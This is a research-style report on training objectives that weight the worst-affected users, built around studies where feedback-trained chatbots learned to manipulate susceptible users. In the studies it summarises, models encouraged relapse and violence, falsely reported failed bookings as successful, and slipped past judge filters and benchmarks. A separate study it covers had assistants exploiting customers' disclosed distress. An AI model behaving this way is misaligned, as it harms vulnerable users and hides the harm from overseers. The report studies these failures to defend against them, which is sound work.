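# Worst-case and distributionally robust training objectives for protecting susceptible users

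## Why an average objective can leave a few users harmed

Ordinary training raises the average score that users give an AI system. A system can score well on average and still seriously harm a small number of people, because a large harm to one user in fifty hardly changes the average. This report is about the users a chatbot can most easily influence, such as someone who depends on it for advice or is looking for permission to start drinking again. Worst-case and distributionally robust training objectives are a proposed way to protect them by giving extra weight to the users the system treats worst.

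Developers first train a chatbot's large language model to predict text, then train it further on judgements of its responses. The signal that this further training maximises is the *measured reward*. The system's *policy* is the rule it ends up with for choosing a response, given the conversation and what it knows of the user. Developers have mostly paid annotators for these judgements, but they are increasingly interested in feedback from users themselves, such as thumbs-up clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that this feedback is free, fits the commercial interest in satisfied users, and promises a more personal service. The paper also describes a danger that mostly doesn't arise with annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score it, so only tricks that work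 on annotators in general raise the reward. When users do the scoring, the model can see each user's writing style, history and perhaps a stored profile, so it could learn tricks that work on particular users.

Meta has already trained on such signals. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts whether a user will attach a "Love" heart to a response, which users of the Meta AI chatbot do for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on that prediction. In live tests, the version that weighted it most heavily drew 28% more hearts than the baseline. As the weight rose, helpfulness scores fell further, safety scores slipped, and the chatbot began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart predictor also tended to score proper refusals lower, since users rarely reward them.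 Although none of this is manipulation of vulnerable people, the 28% rise is an average, and very different distributions of benefit and harm among users could produce it.

We must therefore distinguish measured reward from how users actually fare. A *harm measure* scores how badly the system's influence affects each user, relative to a *baseline* such as an honest policy or no chatbot at all. The *individual effect* is the difference between a user's outcomes under the policy and under the baseline. A *susceptible user* is one whom a system can lead by harmful means to give positive feedback, or to change beliefs or preferences (Williams and colleagues say "gameable"). An *average objective* takes the mean over all users, either of reward alone or of reward minus a penalty for harm.

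Three replacements for the average recur in the literature. A per-user worst-case objective minimises the harm to the most harmed user. An objective based on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) minimises the mean harm among a chosen share of users, say the worst-affected 2%. A group-robust objective minimises the mean harm in whichever predefined group has the highest mean. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is the wider family, in which a developer specifies a set of ways to reweight the data and trains for the least favourable one.

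### Shared behaviour and targeted behaviour

Take a chatbot with 1,000 users, 20 of them susceptible. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

In Case A, the developer makes the chatbot warmer and more validating with everybody. Each of the 20 susceptible users loses 0.5 in welfare because the chatbot now agrees with plans it used to question, while each of the other 980 gains 0.02. The total change in welfare is 980 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.5 = 9.6, or +0.0096 per user, so a developer maximising average welfare would adopt the new behaviour. This is a case of *shared behaviour*, in which the chatbot responds to everyone in the same way, helping most users and harming some.

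The welfare figures in Case A are correct, and someone who thinks that only the sum matters should approve of the result. The disagreement is over how to weigh gains and losses across people. Rejecting the change spares the 20 users a loss of 10 units but denies the other 980 a gain of 19.6. Being warm with the 980 and careful with the 20 would be better in principle, but it requires a policy that can tell the two kinds of user apart.

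In Case B, the chatbot uses that ability to recognise the 20 and manipulate only them, which is called *targeted behaviour*. It treats the 980 as before. The measured reward for each of the 20 rises from 0.6 to 0.9, while each suffers a harm of 0.5. Average reward across all users rises by 20 × 0.3 / 1,000 = 0.006, and average harm is only 20 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.01.

Averaging is only partly to blame for the harm in Case B. Suppose the developer subtracts *w* times the average harm from the average reward. Manipulation then increases the objective as long as 0.006 exceeds 0.01*w*, that is, for any *w* below 0.6. This threshold is 0.3 / 0.5 whether there are 2, 20 or 500 susceptible users, because a policy that distinguishes users lets training determine the response to each of them separately. A heavy enough penalty on average harm would therefore stop the manipulation in Case B, provided the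 harm measure captures the harm. Averaging is more clearly at fault when a developer uses average harm as a ceiling or to trigger an alarm. A rule that tolerates average harm of up to 0.02 would allow Case B, where the average is 0.01, although the mean harm among the worst-affected 2% is 0.5.

Case A resembles an episode from April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it after the model became sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had adjusted the model's default personality and relied too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on sycophancy*, it added that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal, and that its small live tests look at aggregate metrics such as the same thumbs data. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes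 OpenAI's diagnosis that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". As in Case A, everyone got the same default personality and the tests used totals, but we can't tell from the episode how much harm fell on susceptible users in particular.

### An experiment in which 2% of users are susceptible

Experiments suggest that ordinary training can find a strategy like the one in Case B, even though it works on few users. Earlier work on recommender systems showed part of the incentive. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a system that chose political content for users. A standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise them with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more often. Williams and colleagues studied whether a chatbot would learn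 to identify users who were already exploitable, rather than change them, and their work is the main demonstration of targeted behaviour.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already gone through safety training. It used an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs to compare. In each round, the current model held 160 conversations per environment, each from a different starting point, while a second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the model then trained on both. Rounds continued until the reward stopped rising.

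There were four environments:

- In *therapy-talk*, a user brings a problem such as gambling or drug use to a therapy chatbot, and wants the chatbot's blessing for it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the error message.
- In *action-advice*, the user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- In *political-questions*, the user's phrasing gives away a political leaning.

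When every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four environments. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. The booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In action-advice, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful option, and many more users chose it.

In the most relevant experiment, Williams and colleagues dropped the assumption that all users are alike, though only in therapy-talk. Susceptible users had background notes implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the model playing them rewarded approval of their bad habit. The other users' notes implied independence, and those users rewarded being told to stop. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to behave properly with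 everyone else, and the effect showed little sign of fading as their share shrank. This makes sense given the reward, because a uniform style, whether kind or harsh, loses points with some users, and only a policy that treats the two groups differently gets the maximum.

A small change in how a user was described reversed the advice of a chatbot trained with 10% susceptible users. The user was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine who was afraid of losing his job. The chatbot advised him to take a small dose when the notes described him as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth, but urged him not to when they described him as willing to examine what his addiction had done to his family.

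An obvious worry is that the word "gullible" in the notes gave the game away. Follow-up runs, with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, suggest that the label hardly matters:

- Without any notes, but with messages that made the user's type fairly clear, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With messages that made the type hard to guess, the model struggled in one-turn conversations and managed easily with two turns.
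- When the only difference was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, it again learned faster than with the "gullible" notes.
- When the starting points were identical, so that only the conversation could reveal the type, 75% of conversations with susceptible users turned harmful, and so did 20% of those with the others.

Williams and colleagues suspect that calling a user gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. Whatever the reason, deleting sensitive traits from a profile would not have prevented the targeting, because any feature correlated with susceptibility can serve as the cue. The run with identical starting points also shows that the split between shared and targeted behaviour is a matter of degree, since a policy that misclassifies users a fifth of the time also harms people outside the targeted group.

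Standard tests did not detect this harmful behavior. On two public sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, even models trained entirely on exploitable feedback often scored about the same as the original model. The model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original. Benchmark questions contain none of the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so the model answers them as it would answer the other 98% of users.

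The researchers also had models write out their reasoning before answering, though training had never included such reasoning. The models justified almost every harmful reply as being for the user's own good, and they rarely stated a plan to exploit the user openly. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of how a model arrives at its answer, so this is weak evidence about intent. But it suggests that someone who checks the reasoning for admissions of bad faith would miss most of the harmful replies.

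### Two attempted safeguards

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of training on user feedback without producing harmful behaviour. The simpler was to mix safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of human judgements about harmless responses. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix. In therapy-talk, it also improved benchmark scores while the harm continued. That is arguably worse than no effect, because a developer would have taken the better scores as a sign that the model was safer.

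The other safeguard was a filter in which a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed the ones it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the removed replies as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and combining them did not add their benefits together.

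In booking-assistance, the filter changed the kind of harm. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The judge let these remarks through, although it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

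The filter failed in two ways. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge did not recognise the subtler harm. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful after training only on borderline cases that the judge considered acceptable. If training consistently favours the slightly more indulgent of the acceptable replies, the model can become indulgent enough to give unacceptable ones. Both failures matter for robust objectives. An objective that concentrates on the worst-affected 2% still needs a harm measure to identify them, and it will not account for nudging if that measure fails to detect it.

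Williams and colleagues did not test worst-case, CVaR or group-robust objectives. Their work is evidence that the problem exists, but it leaves open whether combining users' rewards differently would solve it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) summarises later work on mitigation, which adds reward terms aimed specifically at deception or has the model monitor itself. As described there, these methods change what the reward counts but not how it weighs one user against another.

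The demonstration has several limitations. The users were language models, and the researchers wrote the exploitable preferences into their instructions. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion requires only a small fraction of real people to give feedback of this kind. That is a fair defence of the claim that targeting can arise, but it does not show how often it does. They concede that some of the set-up is unrealistic, such as the tool that always fails. Conversations lasted one or two turns. Attempts at up to ten steps made training unstable and did not make the model notably more harmful, which may reflect a weak optimiser more than any safety in long conversations. The models were also small. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters showed the same rise in harmful behaviour after feedback training, but even these are much smaller than the systems most people use.

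### Replications and extensions

The closest follow-up is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026), which trained 11 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of therapy-talk, action-advice and political-questions with equal numbers of susceptible and other users. The even split allows a clean measure of targeting, the gap between how harmfully a model treats susceptible users and how harmfully it treats the rest. However, it cannot show whether models learn to target susceptible users when they are only 2% of the total.

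Targeting appeared again, but less uniformly than the original study might suggest. In therapy-talk, larger models exploited susceptible users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap. In action-advice and political-questions, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues altered action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Giving the chatbot the role of a therapist alone removed the link between size and exploitation. The correlations came close to those of therapy-talk only after they also stated the users' vulnerability outright and removed the differences in writing style. They think larger models respond better to an explicit warning and are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone. The latter is worrying because real users are seldom explicitly identified as vulnerable.

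The protection in therapy-talk came from safety training rather than model size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training showed gaps as large as those of the smallest chat models. The gap before training did not reliably predict the gap after it, and most safety benchmarks were also poor predictors. Scores on a sycophancy benchmark predicted exploitation in action-advice (a correlation of −0.87, where higher scores mean less sycophancy), but not significantly in the other two environments.

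The two teams disagree about whether better training methods would make manipulation more effective. Williams and colleagues expect that they would, and treat KTO as a stand-in for stronger optimisers. Eshuijs and colleagues used a different algorithm, GRPO, which in their study compared five responses to the same prompt. GRPO can reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produces it occasionally for that user. The KTO set-up selects the highest- and lowest-scoring of 160 conversations, so a single rare success can enter the training data. On this account, a well-trained model has some protection against learning harmful replies, which the original experiment partly bypassed. The studies also differ in their models and mix of users, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

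Eshuijs and colleagues also observed that high reward from susceptible users did not require harm. In the two advice environments, replies that asked the user questions earned better ratings, and several larger models reached high reward with little exploitation. The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in Case B may therefore be partly achievable honestly. If so, an objective that rules out the manipulation gives up less than the full 0.3. These results also rest on simulated feedback, from a reward judge whose scores agreed poorly with a second model's.

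Both studies leave open whether larger and newer models can do this sort of targeting. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) supplies some evidence, though the behavior it measured came from a hidden instruction rather than from training. The study gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and instructed them to steer the customer towards an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, for example that money was extremely tight or that it was no issue. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's option, and 12 used disclosed distress or money trouble to do so. Among the nine open models, disclosing distress raised the rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points over the matched control, and disclosing financial strain raised it by 10.4 points. For the newest Gemini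 model in the set, the increases were 19.4 and 21.6 points.

The pattern had exceptions. Customers who said they knew little were exploited slightly less than those who claimed knowledge. GPT-5.4-mini used money worries less against customers who had them than against those who did not, and GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. So a capable model need not behave this way. For most of the other models, though, a single sentence was enough to prompt the behavior, without any feedback training. The scenarios were synthetic and one turn long, and Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not what customers did afterwards.

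## Choosing what to measure for each user

The simplest robust objective keeps the measured reward and trains for the users who score lowest on it. In Case B, this protects nobody. The 20 manipulated users score 0.9, so they appear better served than the other 980, who score 0.6. The lowest-scoring 2% therefore all come from the 980. The manipulation doesn't change their scores, so it doesn't change the objective.

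The problem is worse if susceptible users dislike honest advice, as the simulated ones in therapy-talk did, and score it 0.4 instead of 0.6. They are then the lowest-scoring 2%. Manipulating them raises the mean of the lowest 2% from 0.4 to 0.6, because that group now consists of users who received honest advice, while average reward rises by only 0.01. The worst-case objective would therefore reward the manipulation twenty times as strongly as ordinary training does. To avoid this, a robust objective has to define its worst cases by a separate measure of harm.

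### Wellbeing, effects and preference shifts

That measure could be each user's level of wellbeing, the individual effect of the chatbot on that user, or the shift it induces in what the user wants. Levels and effects can point to different people, as four invented users show:

| User | Wellbeing without the chatbot | Wellbeing with it | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | −3 |
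| Carla | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Dan | 5 | 7 | +2 |

Ana is the worst off with the chatbot, although it has helped her, and Ben, whom it has harmed most, is still better off than she is. Training to raise the lowest level of wellbeing would therefore focus on Ana's conversations and ignore Ben's. That may suit someone who thinks help should go first to people who have least, but it does nothing about the harm the chatbot causes. Comparing the two columns as distributions doesn't reveal Ben's loss either. Ranked from lowest to highest, the scores are 2, 5, 6, 8 without the chatbot and 3, 5, 7, 8 with it, so the score at every rank is at least as high with the chatbot as without it.

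The level of wellbeing is a practical measure because developers can ask users about it. But a user's answer may depend on preferences that the chatbot has changed. For example, a user it has persuaded to take a small dose of methamphetamine may report a good week. Measuring preference shifts is an attempt to avoid this problem by estimating how much a user's preferences differ from what they would otherwise have been. However, the size of a shift doesn't show whether it is an improvement, since a user who stops wanting the drug has changed as much as one who starts.

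The individual effect most closely matches the aim of protecting susceptible users, because it separates what the system did to a person from how that person would have fared without it. It is also the hardest of the three to measure.

### Predicting how a system will change its users

The main worked-out method for preference shifts comes from research on recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. In their model, a list of numbers *u* describes a user's current preferences, and an item with features *x* is worth *u*·*x* to that user. At each step the recommender shows a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's preferences may change.

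Nobody can observe *u*, so the method assumes a choice rule in which the odds of a user picking an item grow exponentially with the item's value to that user. A neural network then learns from records of what past recommenders showed and what people picked. It takes a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over that user's next preferences. The choice rule turns this distribution into a prediction of the next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the real picks, so the estimated preferences are those that best explain the picks under the assumed rule.

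The method forecasts the effect of a new recommender by running the network forward from a user's real history. The new recommender produces a selection, the network and the choice rule simulate the user's pick, and the method adds this simulated step to the history as if it had happened. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible futures for each user.

The forecast then needs something to be compared with. Carroll and colleagues use two reference paths, which they call "safe shifts". One assumes that preferences stay where they started. The other is the path they would take under a recommender that shows items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a reference path is

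*D* = Σ E[*x*·*u*(policy) − *x*·*u*(reference)],

where the sum runs over time steps and *x* is the item the user picked under the policy. *D* is large when a user values what the recommender serves only because of preferences that the recommender brought about.

During training, the penalised objective is the sum of engagement, the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences, and their value under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. All three terms had equal weight in the experiments.

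In simulation, a recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained with ordinary reinforcement learning pushed users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable. Its cumulative engagement was 7.49, but the same items were worth −0.08 by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the random-recommender reference. Adding the penalty lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the other two values to 6.21 and 4.57. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, though it is about 30%.

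Those figures rely on the true rules for how the simulated users changed. When the learned network was used for both the training simulations and the evaluation, the penalised recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised recommender's total over the three measures at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised one was nearly right (15.15 against a true total of 15.52). The network's largest error was therefore to overestimate the total for the recommender that manipulated people.

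The method averages over users in several places: *D* is an expected value, the objective is a mean over all users, and one network learns from everyone's history. Averaging was reasonable in this experiment because all the simulated users started with similar preferences and changed by the same rule. But if a recommender shifts 98% of users by 0.1 and the other 2% by 5, the mean shift is about 0.2. If the users' histories don't reveal who belongs to the 2%, the network will predict a shift of about 0.2 for each user. Replacing the mean in the objective with the worst 2% would then change nothing, because the predictions don't distinguish the unusual users from the rest.

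A network could learn to recognise the susceptible 2% of users from their histories, but they supply only about 2% of its training examples. Their susceptibility might also show only in response to content that past recommenders rarely served. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would help with unfamiliar policies, and such records would presumably help here too. The method is harder to apply to a chatbot because its users write free text instead of picking from a list, which leaves no obvious choice rule from which to infer their preferences.

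### Effects that nobody can observe

A simulator can run the same user under each policy and subtract one outcome from the other, but this is impossible with real people. Ben either used the chatbot this month or did not, and we can't observe what his wellbeing would have been otherwise. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A randomised experiment solves it for averages, because the two groups are alike on the whole, but it can't tell us how Ben would have fared in the other group.

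Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, works out how much can still be learned about the people a change affects worst. Let *Y*(1) be a person's outcome with the change, *Y*(0) the same person's outcome without it, and δ = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) the individual effect. Higher outcomes are better, so the worst-affected people have the lowest δ, and a more negative tail is worse. The conditional value-at-risk of the effects at level α is

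CVaR(δ) = max over β of { β + (1/α) · E[min(δ − β, 0)] }.

The best β is the cut-off below which the worst-affected share α falls, and at that β the expression equals the mean effect below the cut-off. The formula also handles ties at the cut-off. In Case B at α = 2%, setting β = 0 gives (1/0.02) × 0.02 × (−0.5) = −0.5, the full harm to the victims. At α = 10% the same calculation gives −0.1, because the worst-affected 10% also includes 80 unaffected users.

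To show why data cannot settle this number, Kallus takes outcomes that follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each condition, and lets ρ be the correlation between a person's two outcomes. The CVaR at 10% is then

average effect − 1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ).

If ρ = 1, everyone has the same effect and the tail equals the average. At ρ = 0 the tail is about 2.5 below the average, and at ρ = −1 it is 3.5 below. An experiment with enough participants reveals both outcome distributions exactly, but no number of participants can reveal ρ, because nobody supplies both outcomes. Comparing the bottom tenth of one group with the bottom tenth of the other doesn't help either, since they may be different kinds of people.

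### Why averaging within profiles hides the tail

A natural response is to sort people by what is known about them and estimate the average effect within each profile. Write *X* for the recorded characteristics and τ(*X*) for the average effect among people who share them. Kallus proves that

CVaR(δ) ≤ CVaR(τ(*X*)),

so the tail of the profile averages is never worse than the true tail, and it is usually milder. The reason is that the worst-affected 2% of profiles is only one of many possible ways to pick out 2% of people, while the true tail is the worst of all those ways.

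Suppose the only relevant characteristic on record in Case B is whether a user has mentioned addiction, and 200 users have, including all 20 victims. The average effect among those 200 is 20 × (−0.5) / 200 = −0.05, so the worst 2% of estimated effects also average −0.05. The true average for the worst 2% is −0.5, which is ten times as bad.

The choice of what to measure matters a great deal for chatbots, because the policy has access to the whole conversation. Williams and colleagues found that their model needed only two turns to identify exploitable users. A harm estimate based on age, country and subscription type would average over differences that the policy acts on. The estimate should use at least all the information about a user that is available to the policy. Even then, it averages over whatever makes two users with the same conversation react differently.

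The developer can still use the inequality to detect harm. If the tail of the profile averages is negative, the true tail is at least as bad, so some sizeable group is worse off. A positive figure does not rule this out. Kallus shows that in a randomised experiment with known assignment probabilities, even a wrong model of τ(*X*) gives a valid, though looser, bound in large samples.

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, also arrive at the CVaR of the profile averages when they examine whether a study's finding would hold in a different population. In their setting, it is the worst average effect in any subpopulation, described by its recorded characteristics, that makes up at least a share α of the participants. They suggest varying α to find where the worst-case effect changes sign, which gives the smallest group size for which the overall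 finding still holds. Smaller groups require larger samples, so a developer concerned about 2% of users will need far more data than one who only wants the average.

Without further assumptions about how effects vary within profiles, the true tail could be worse than the profile averages by any amount. Kallus gives several lower bounds that depend on this variation. If nobody's effect falls more than *b* below the average for their profile, the true CVaR is at most *b* below the estimated one. This bound is easy to use but hard to justify, because choosing *b* requires an assumption about the people whose effects the averages hide. A second bound limits the gap to the standard deviation of effects within profiles, averaged over everyone and divided by 2α. In the addiction example, the averaged standard deviation is 0.03, so at α = 2% the gap could be as large as 0.75, while the real gap is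 0.45. Dividing by 2α makes this bound weak for the small groups that matter here.

The standard deviation of effects also depends on the correlation ρ, which is unknown. A developer can assume the least favourable value, −1, which gives a safe but often very wide bound, or argue for a higher value, which gives a tighter one.

Kallus applied these tools to a large French experiment with job-search counselling, to see how replacing a privately run programme with a publicly run one would affect whether people found work within six months. The average effect was a gain of 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8), so a policymaker might well approve the switch, especially if it saved money. But when he used the full set of background variables, a group comprising 56% of participants had a negative average effect at 90% confidence. When he used only age, dropping out of high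 school, African national origin and living in the Paris region, the shorter list hid this problem, and he found no significant risk in the same experiment.

The 56% is the size of a group whose average effect is negative, and that group includes many people whom the switch would not affect at all. With a yes-or-no outcome and a non-negative average effect, the switch could make at most half the participants worse off. Each confidence interval applies to a single group size, so picking the most striking of a hundred sizes somewhat overstates the certainty.

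### Counting the people who lose

When the outcome is yes or no, a simpler measure is the share of people who would have had the good outcome without the change but have the bad one with it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this the fraction negatively affected. Suppose half of users click under the old version of a product and half under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker, so the fraction negatively affected could be anything from 0 to 50%.

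Accounting for people's characteristics narrows the possible range for the fraction of people harmed by a change. Within each profile, that fraction is at least the drop in the rate of good outcomes, if there is a drop, and at most the smaller of two rates: good outcomes without the change and bad outcomes with it. Averaging these limits over profiles gives the tightest range that the data allow. When Kallus ignored characteristics in the French experiment, the lower limit was zero for several changes. When characteristics were included, it was above zero for the switch from private to public counselling, and even for the switch from standard services to either intensive programme. Those changes must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found.

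An assumption about ρ narrows the range further. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) show in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* that the value of ρ within a profile determines the fraction negatively affected. In the clicking example, that fraction is 0.25 − 0.25ρ. Assuming that ρ is not negative cuts the upper limit from 50% to 25%, and assuming that it lies between 0 and 0.5 gives a range from 12.5% to 25%. They consider a positive correlation plausible in medicine, because a healthy patient tends to do well with or without a drug. The assumption is harder to justify for a chatbot that targets people, because the targeted users who would have stayed sober without it may be the ones it persuades to relapse.

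The fraction negatively affected also doesn't measure how much each person loses. If the 20 victims in Case B each lost 5 instead of 0.5, the fraction would still be 2%. It is useful for finding out whether a change harms anyone, but a worst-case objective cannot use it to identify the most serious harms.

### Training against individual harm

These papers measure harm after an experiment, whereas *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) builds an estimate of harm into training. It counts an action as harming a person if the outcome is strictly worse than a reference action would have produced for the same person at the same step. The harm rate is the probability of such harm among people in a given state, and the harm value also accounts for the size of the loss.

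Training then has two stages:

1. From past records, estimate the mean and variance of the outcome for every state and action. Combine these with an assumed correlation ρ to calculate the harm rate, then subtract β times the harm rate from each recorded outcome. Here β sets how heavily harm counts.
2. Run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, on the adjusted records. It estimates the long-run value of every action and chooses the best.

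For normally distributed outcomes, the harm rate is Φ((*r*′ − *r*)/σ). Here *r* and *r*′ are the mean outcomes of the chosen and reference actions, σ is the standard deviation of the difference between a person's outcomes under the two actions, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An action can therefore have a better average outcome than the reference and still have a high harm rate if people's responses vary enough.

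Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months, with four possible drug combinations. Ordinary training reached an average outcome of 6.063 with a harm rate of 26.8%. With ρ assumed to be 0 and β set to 3, the new method reached 5.324 with a harm rate of 12.2%. At β = 7, it reached 5.095 with a harm rate of 6.5%. Compared with ordinary training, that harm rate is about three quarters lower and the average outcome is 16% worse. In separate simulations, where both outcomes of every decision were known, the method also produced the least harm of the policies tested.

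The HIV result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows which of those patients a treatment harmed, so the evaluation used the same kind of estimated harm rate that training had penalised. The sensitivity check is also hard to interpret, because the paper reports 26.8% for the ordinary policy under all three values of ρ tested, even though its formula depends on ρ.

For susceptible users, the definition of harm is more useful than the objective, which subtracts an average harm rate and ignores the tail. In Case B, a large enough penalty on average harm works if the estimator can identify the 20 victims and assign them a harm rate of 100%. If its only information were that 200 users had mentioned addiction, it would assign all of them a rate of 10%, and the penalty on manipulating a victim would fall to a tenth. Li and colleagues also compare outcomes one step at a time. A reply that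 pleases a user today and deepens dependence over several months would count as harm only if the outcome at that step already reflected the damage.

### Which baseline to use

Each of these methods measures harm against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a chatbot appears to help or harm a user. For example, a user's wellbeing might be 4 without any chatbot, 6 with an honest chatbot, 5 with last month's version of the chatbot she uses, and 5 with the current version, which manipulates her. The current version's effect on her is +1 relative to no chatbot, −1 relative to the honest chatbot and 0 relative to last month's version.

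Taking no use as the baseline fits the everyday idea that a product has harmed someone who would have been better off without it. A developer can estimate average effects against this baseline by withholding the chatbot from a random group, and the comparison includes indirect harms such as lost sleep or neglected friends. But general usefulness can offset manipulation, as it does for this user, so a chatbot that helps people enough with their paperwork could exploit them a good deal and still show no harm.

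The previous version is the easiest baseline to use, because ordinary live tests already compare new with old. Li and colleagues also allow an existing policy to serve as the reference, with the aim of improving on it. But if the old version was already manipulative, a new version that continues the manipulation counts as harmless. Small losses can also accumulate. Ten updates that each made a user worse off by 0.1 would all pass a limit of 0.2 per update, for a total loss of 1.

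Carroll and colleagues' two references both have drawbacks when applied to a chatbot. Starting preferences are the easiest to record, but a system that stays close to them resists every change, including recovery from an addiction, and Carroll and colleagues warn against keeping people's preferences static. Random recommendations let people change, but random replies in a conversation would be useless to the user, so they are a poor guide to how the user would change without the system's influence. The penalised objective combines the two references, which reduces the reliance on either one.

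Comparing the trained policy with an honest one isolates the effect of manipulation best. A developer can randomly assign users to one of the two policies, or run the same simulated user through both. Both policies are generally useful, so that usefulness largely cancels out in the comparison. However, someone must decide what honest treatment means for each kind of user and build a policy that provides it. Regret is a stricter measure still, because it compares each user's result with the best one attainable for that user.

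The honest policy seems the best baseline for training, with a no-use group as a check on it. The check is useful because an honest chatbot that curtly refuses to help a frightened user could leave him worse off than no chatbot, and a manipulative one would then look good by comparison.

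## Choosing how to combine users into one objective

A developer with 1,000 users has 1,000 harm scores, but training can only raise or lower a single number. The rule that combines the scores determines whose harm counts and by how much. Here *h*ᵢ is the harm to user *i* relative to the chosen baseline, and *r*ᵢ is that user's measured reward. Harm is the individual effect with its sign reversed, so a user who gains has a negative harm. In Case A, where the chatbot becomes warmer with everybody, *h* is 0.5 for the 20 susceptible users and −0.02 for the other 980. In Case B, where it manipulates only the 20, *h* is 0.5 for them and 0 for everyone else.

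### Penalties and budgets on average harm

The simplest rule subtracts a multiple of harm from reward and averages the result over all *n* users:

maximise (1/*n*) Σ (*r*ᵢ − *w*·*h*ᵢ).

Here *w* is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of harm. In Case B, any *w* above 0.6 removes the incentive to manipulate, whatever the share of susceptible users. In Case A, average harm is −0.0096 because the gains outweigh the losses, so subtracting *w* times average harm increases the score. A developer who raises *w* to protect users therefore strengthens the incentive for the new behaviour.

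The alternative is to set a budget *d* for average harm:

maximise (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ, subject to (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ ≤ *d*.

Developers already train language models in this form, though they average over prompts and responses instead of users. *Safe RLHF* (2023) applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training a chatbot on human judgements. It uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score the cost of harm, and maximises expected helpfulness while keeping expected cost under a limit. The paper begins with a limit on every response, then replaces it with a limit on the average because safety is hard to guarantee for all possible responses. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the method then turns the budget into a penalty and maximises

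E[*r* − λ(*c* − *d*)],

where *c* is the cost and training adjusts λ as it goes. This resembles the fixed penalty, but λ is not a fixed price. While average cost stays below *d*, λ can fall to zero, and further harm then costs nothing until the budget runs out.

A budget of 0.01 permits Case B, where average harm is exactly 0.01. For 1,000 users, that budget allows 10 units of harm in total, enough to manipulate 20 people at 0.5 each. If 500 users were susceptible, it would still allow 20 victims, and training would favour manipulating those who yield the most reward per unit of harm. In a service with 100 million users, it would allow two million victims.

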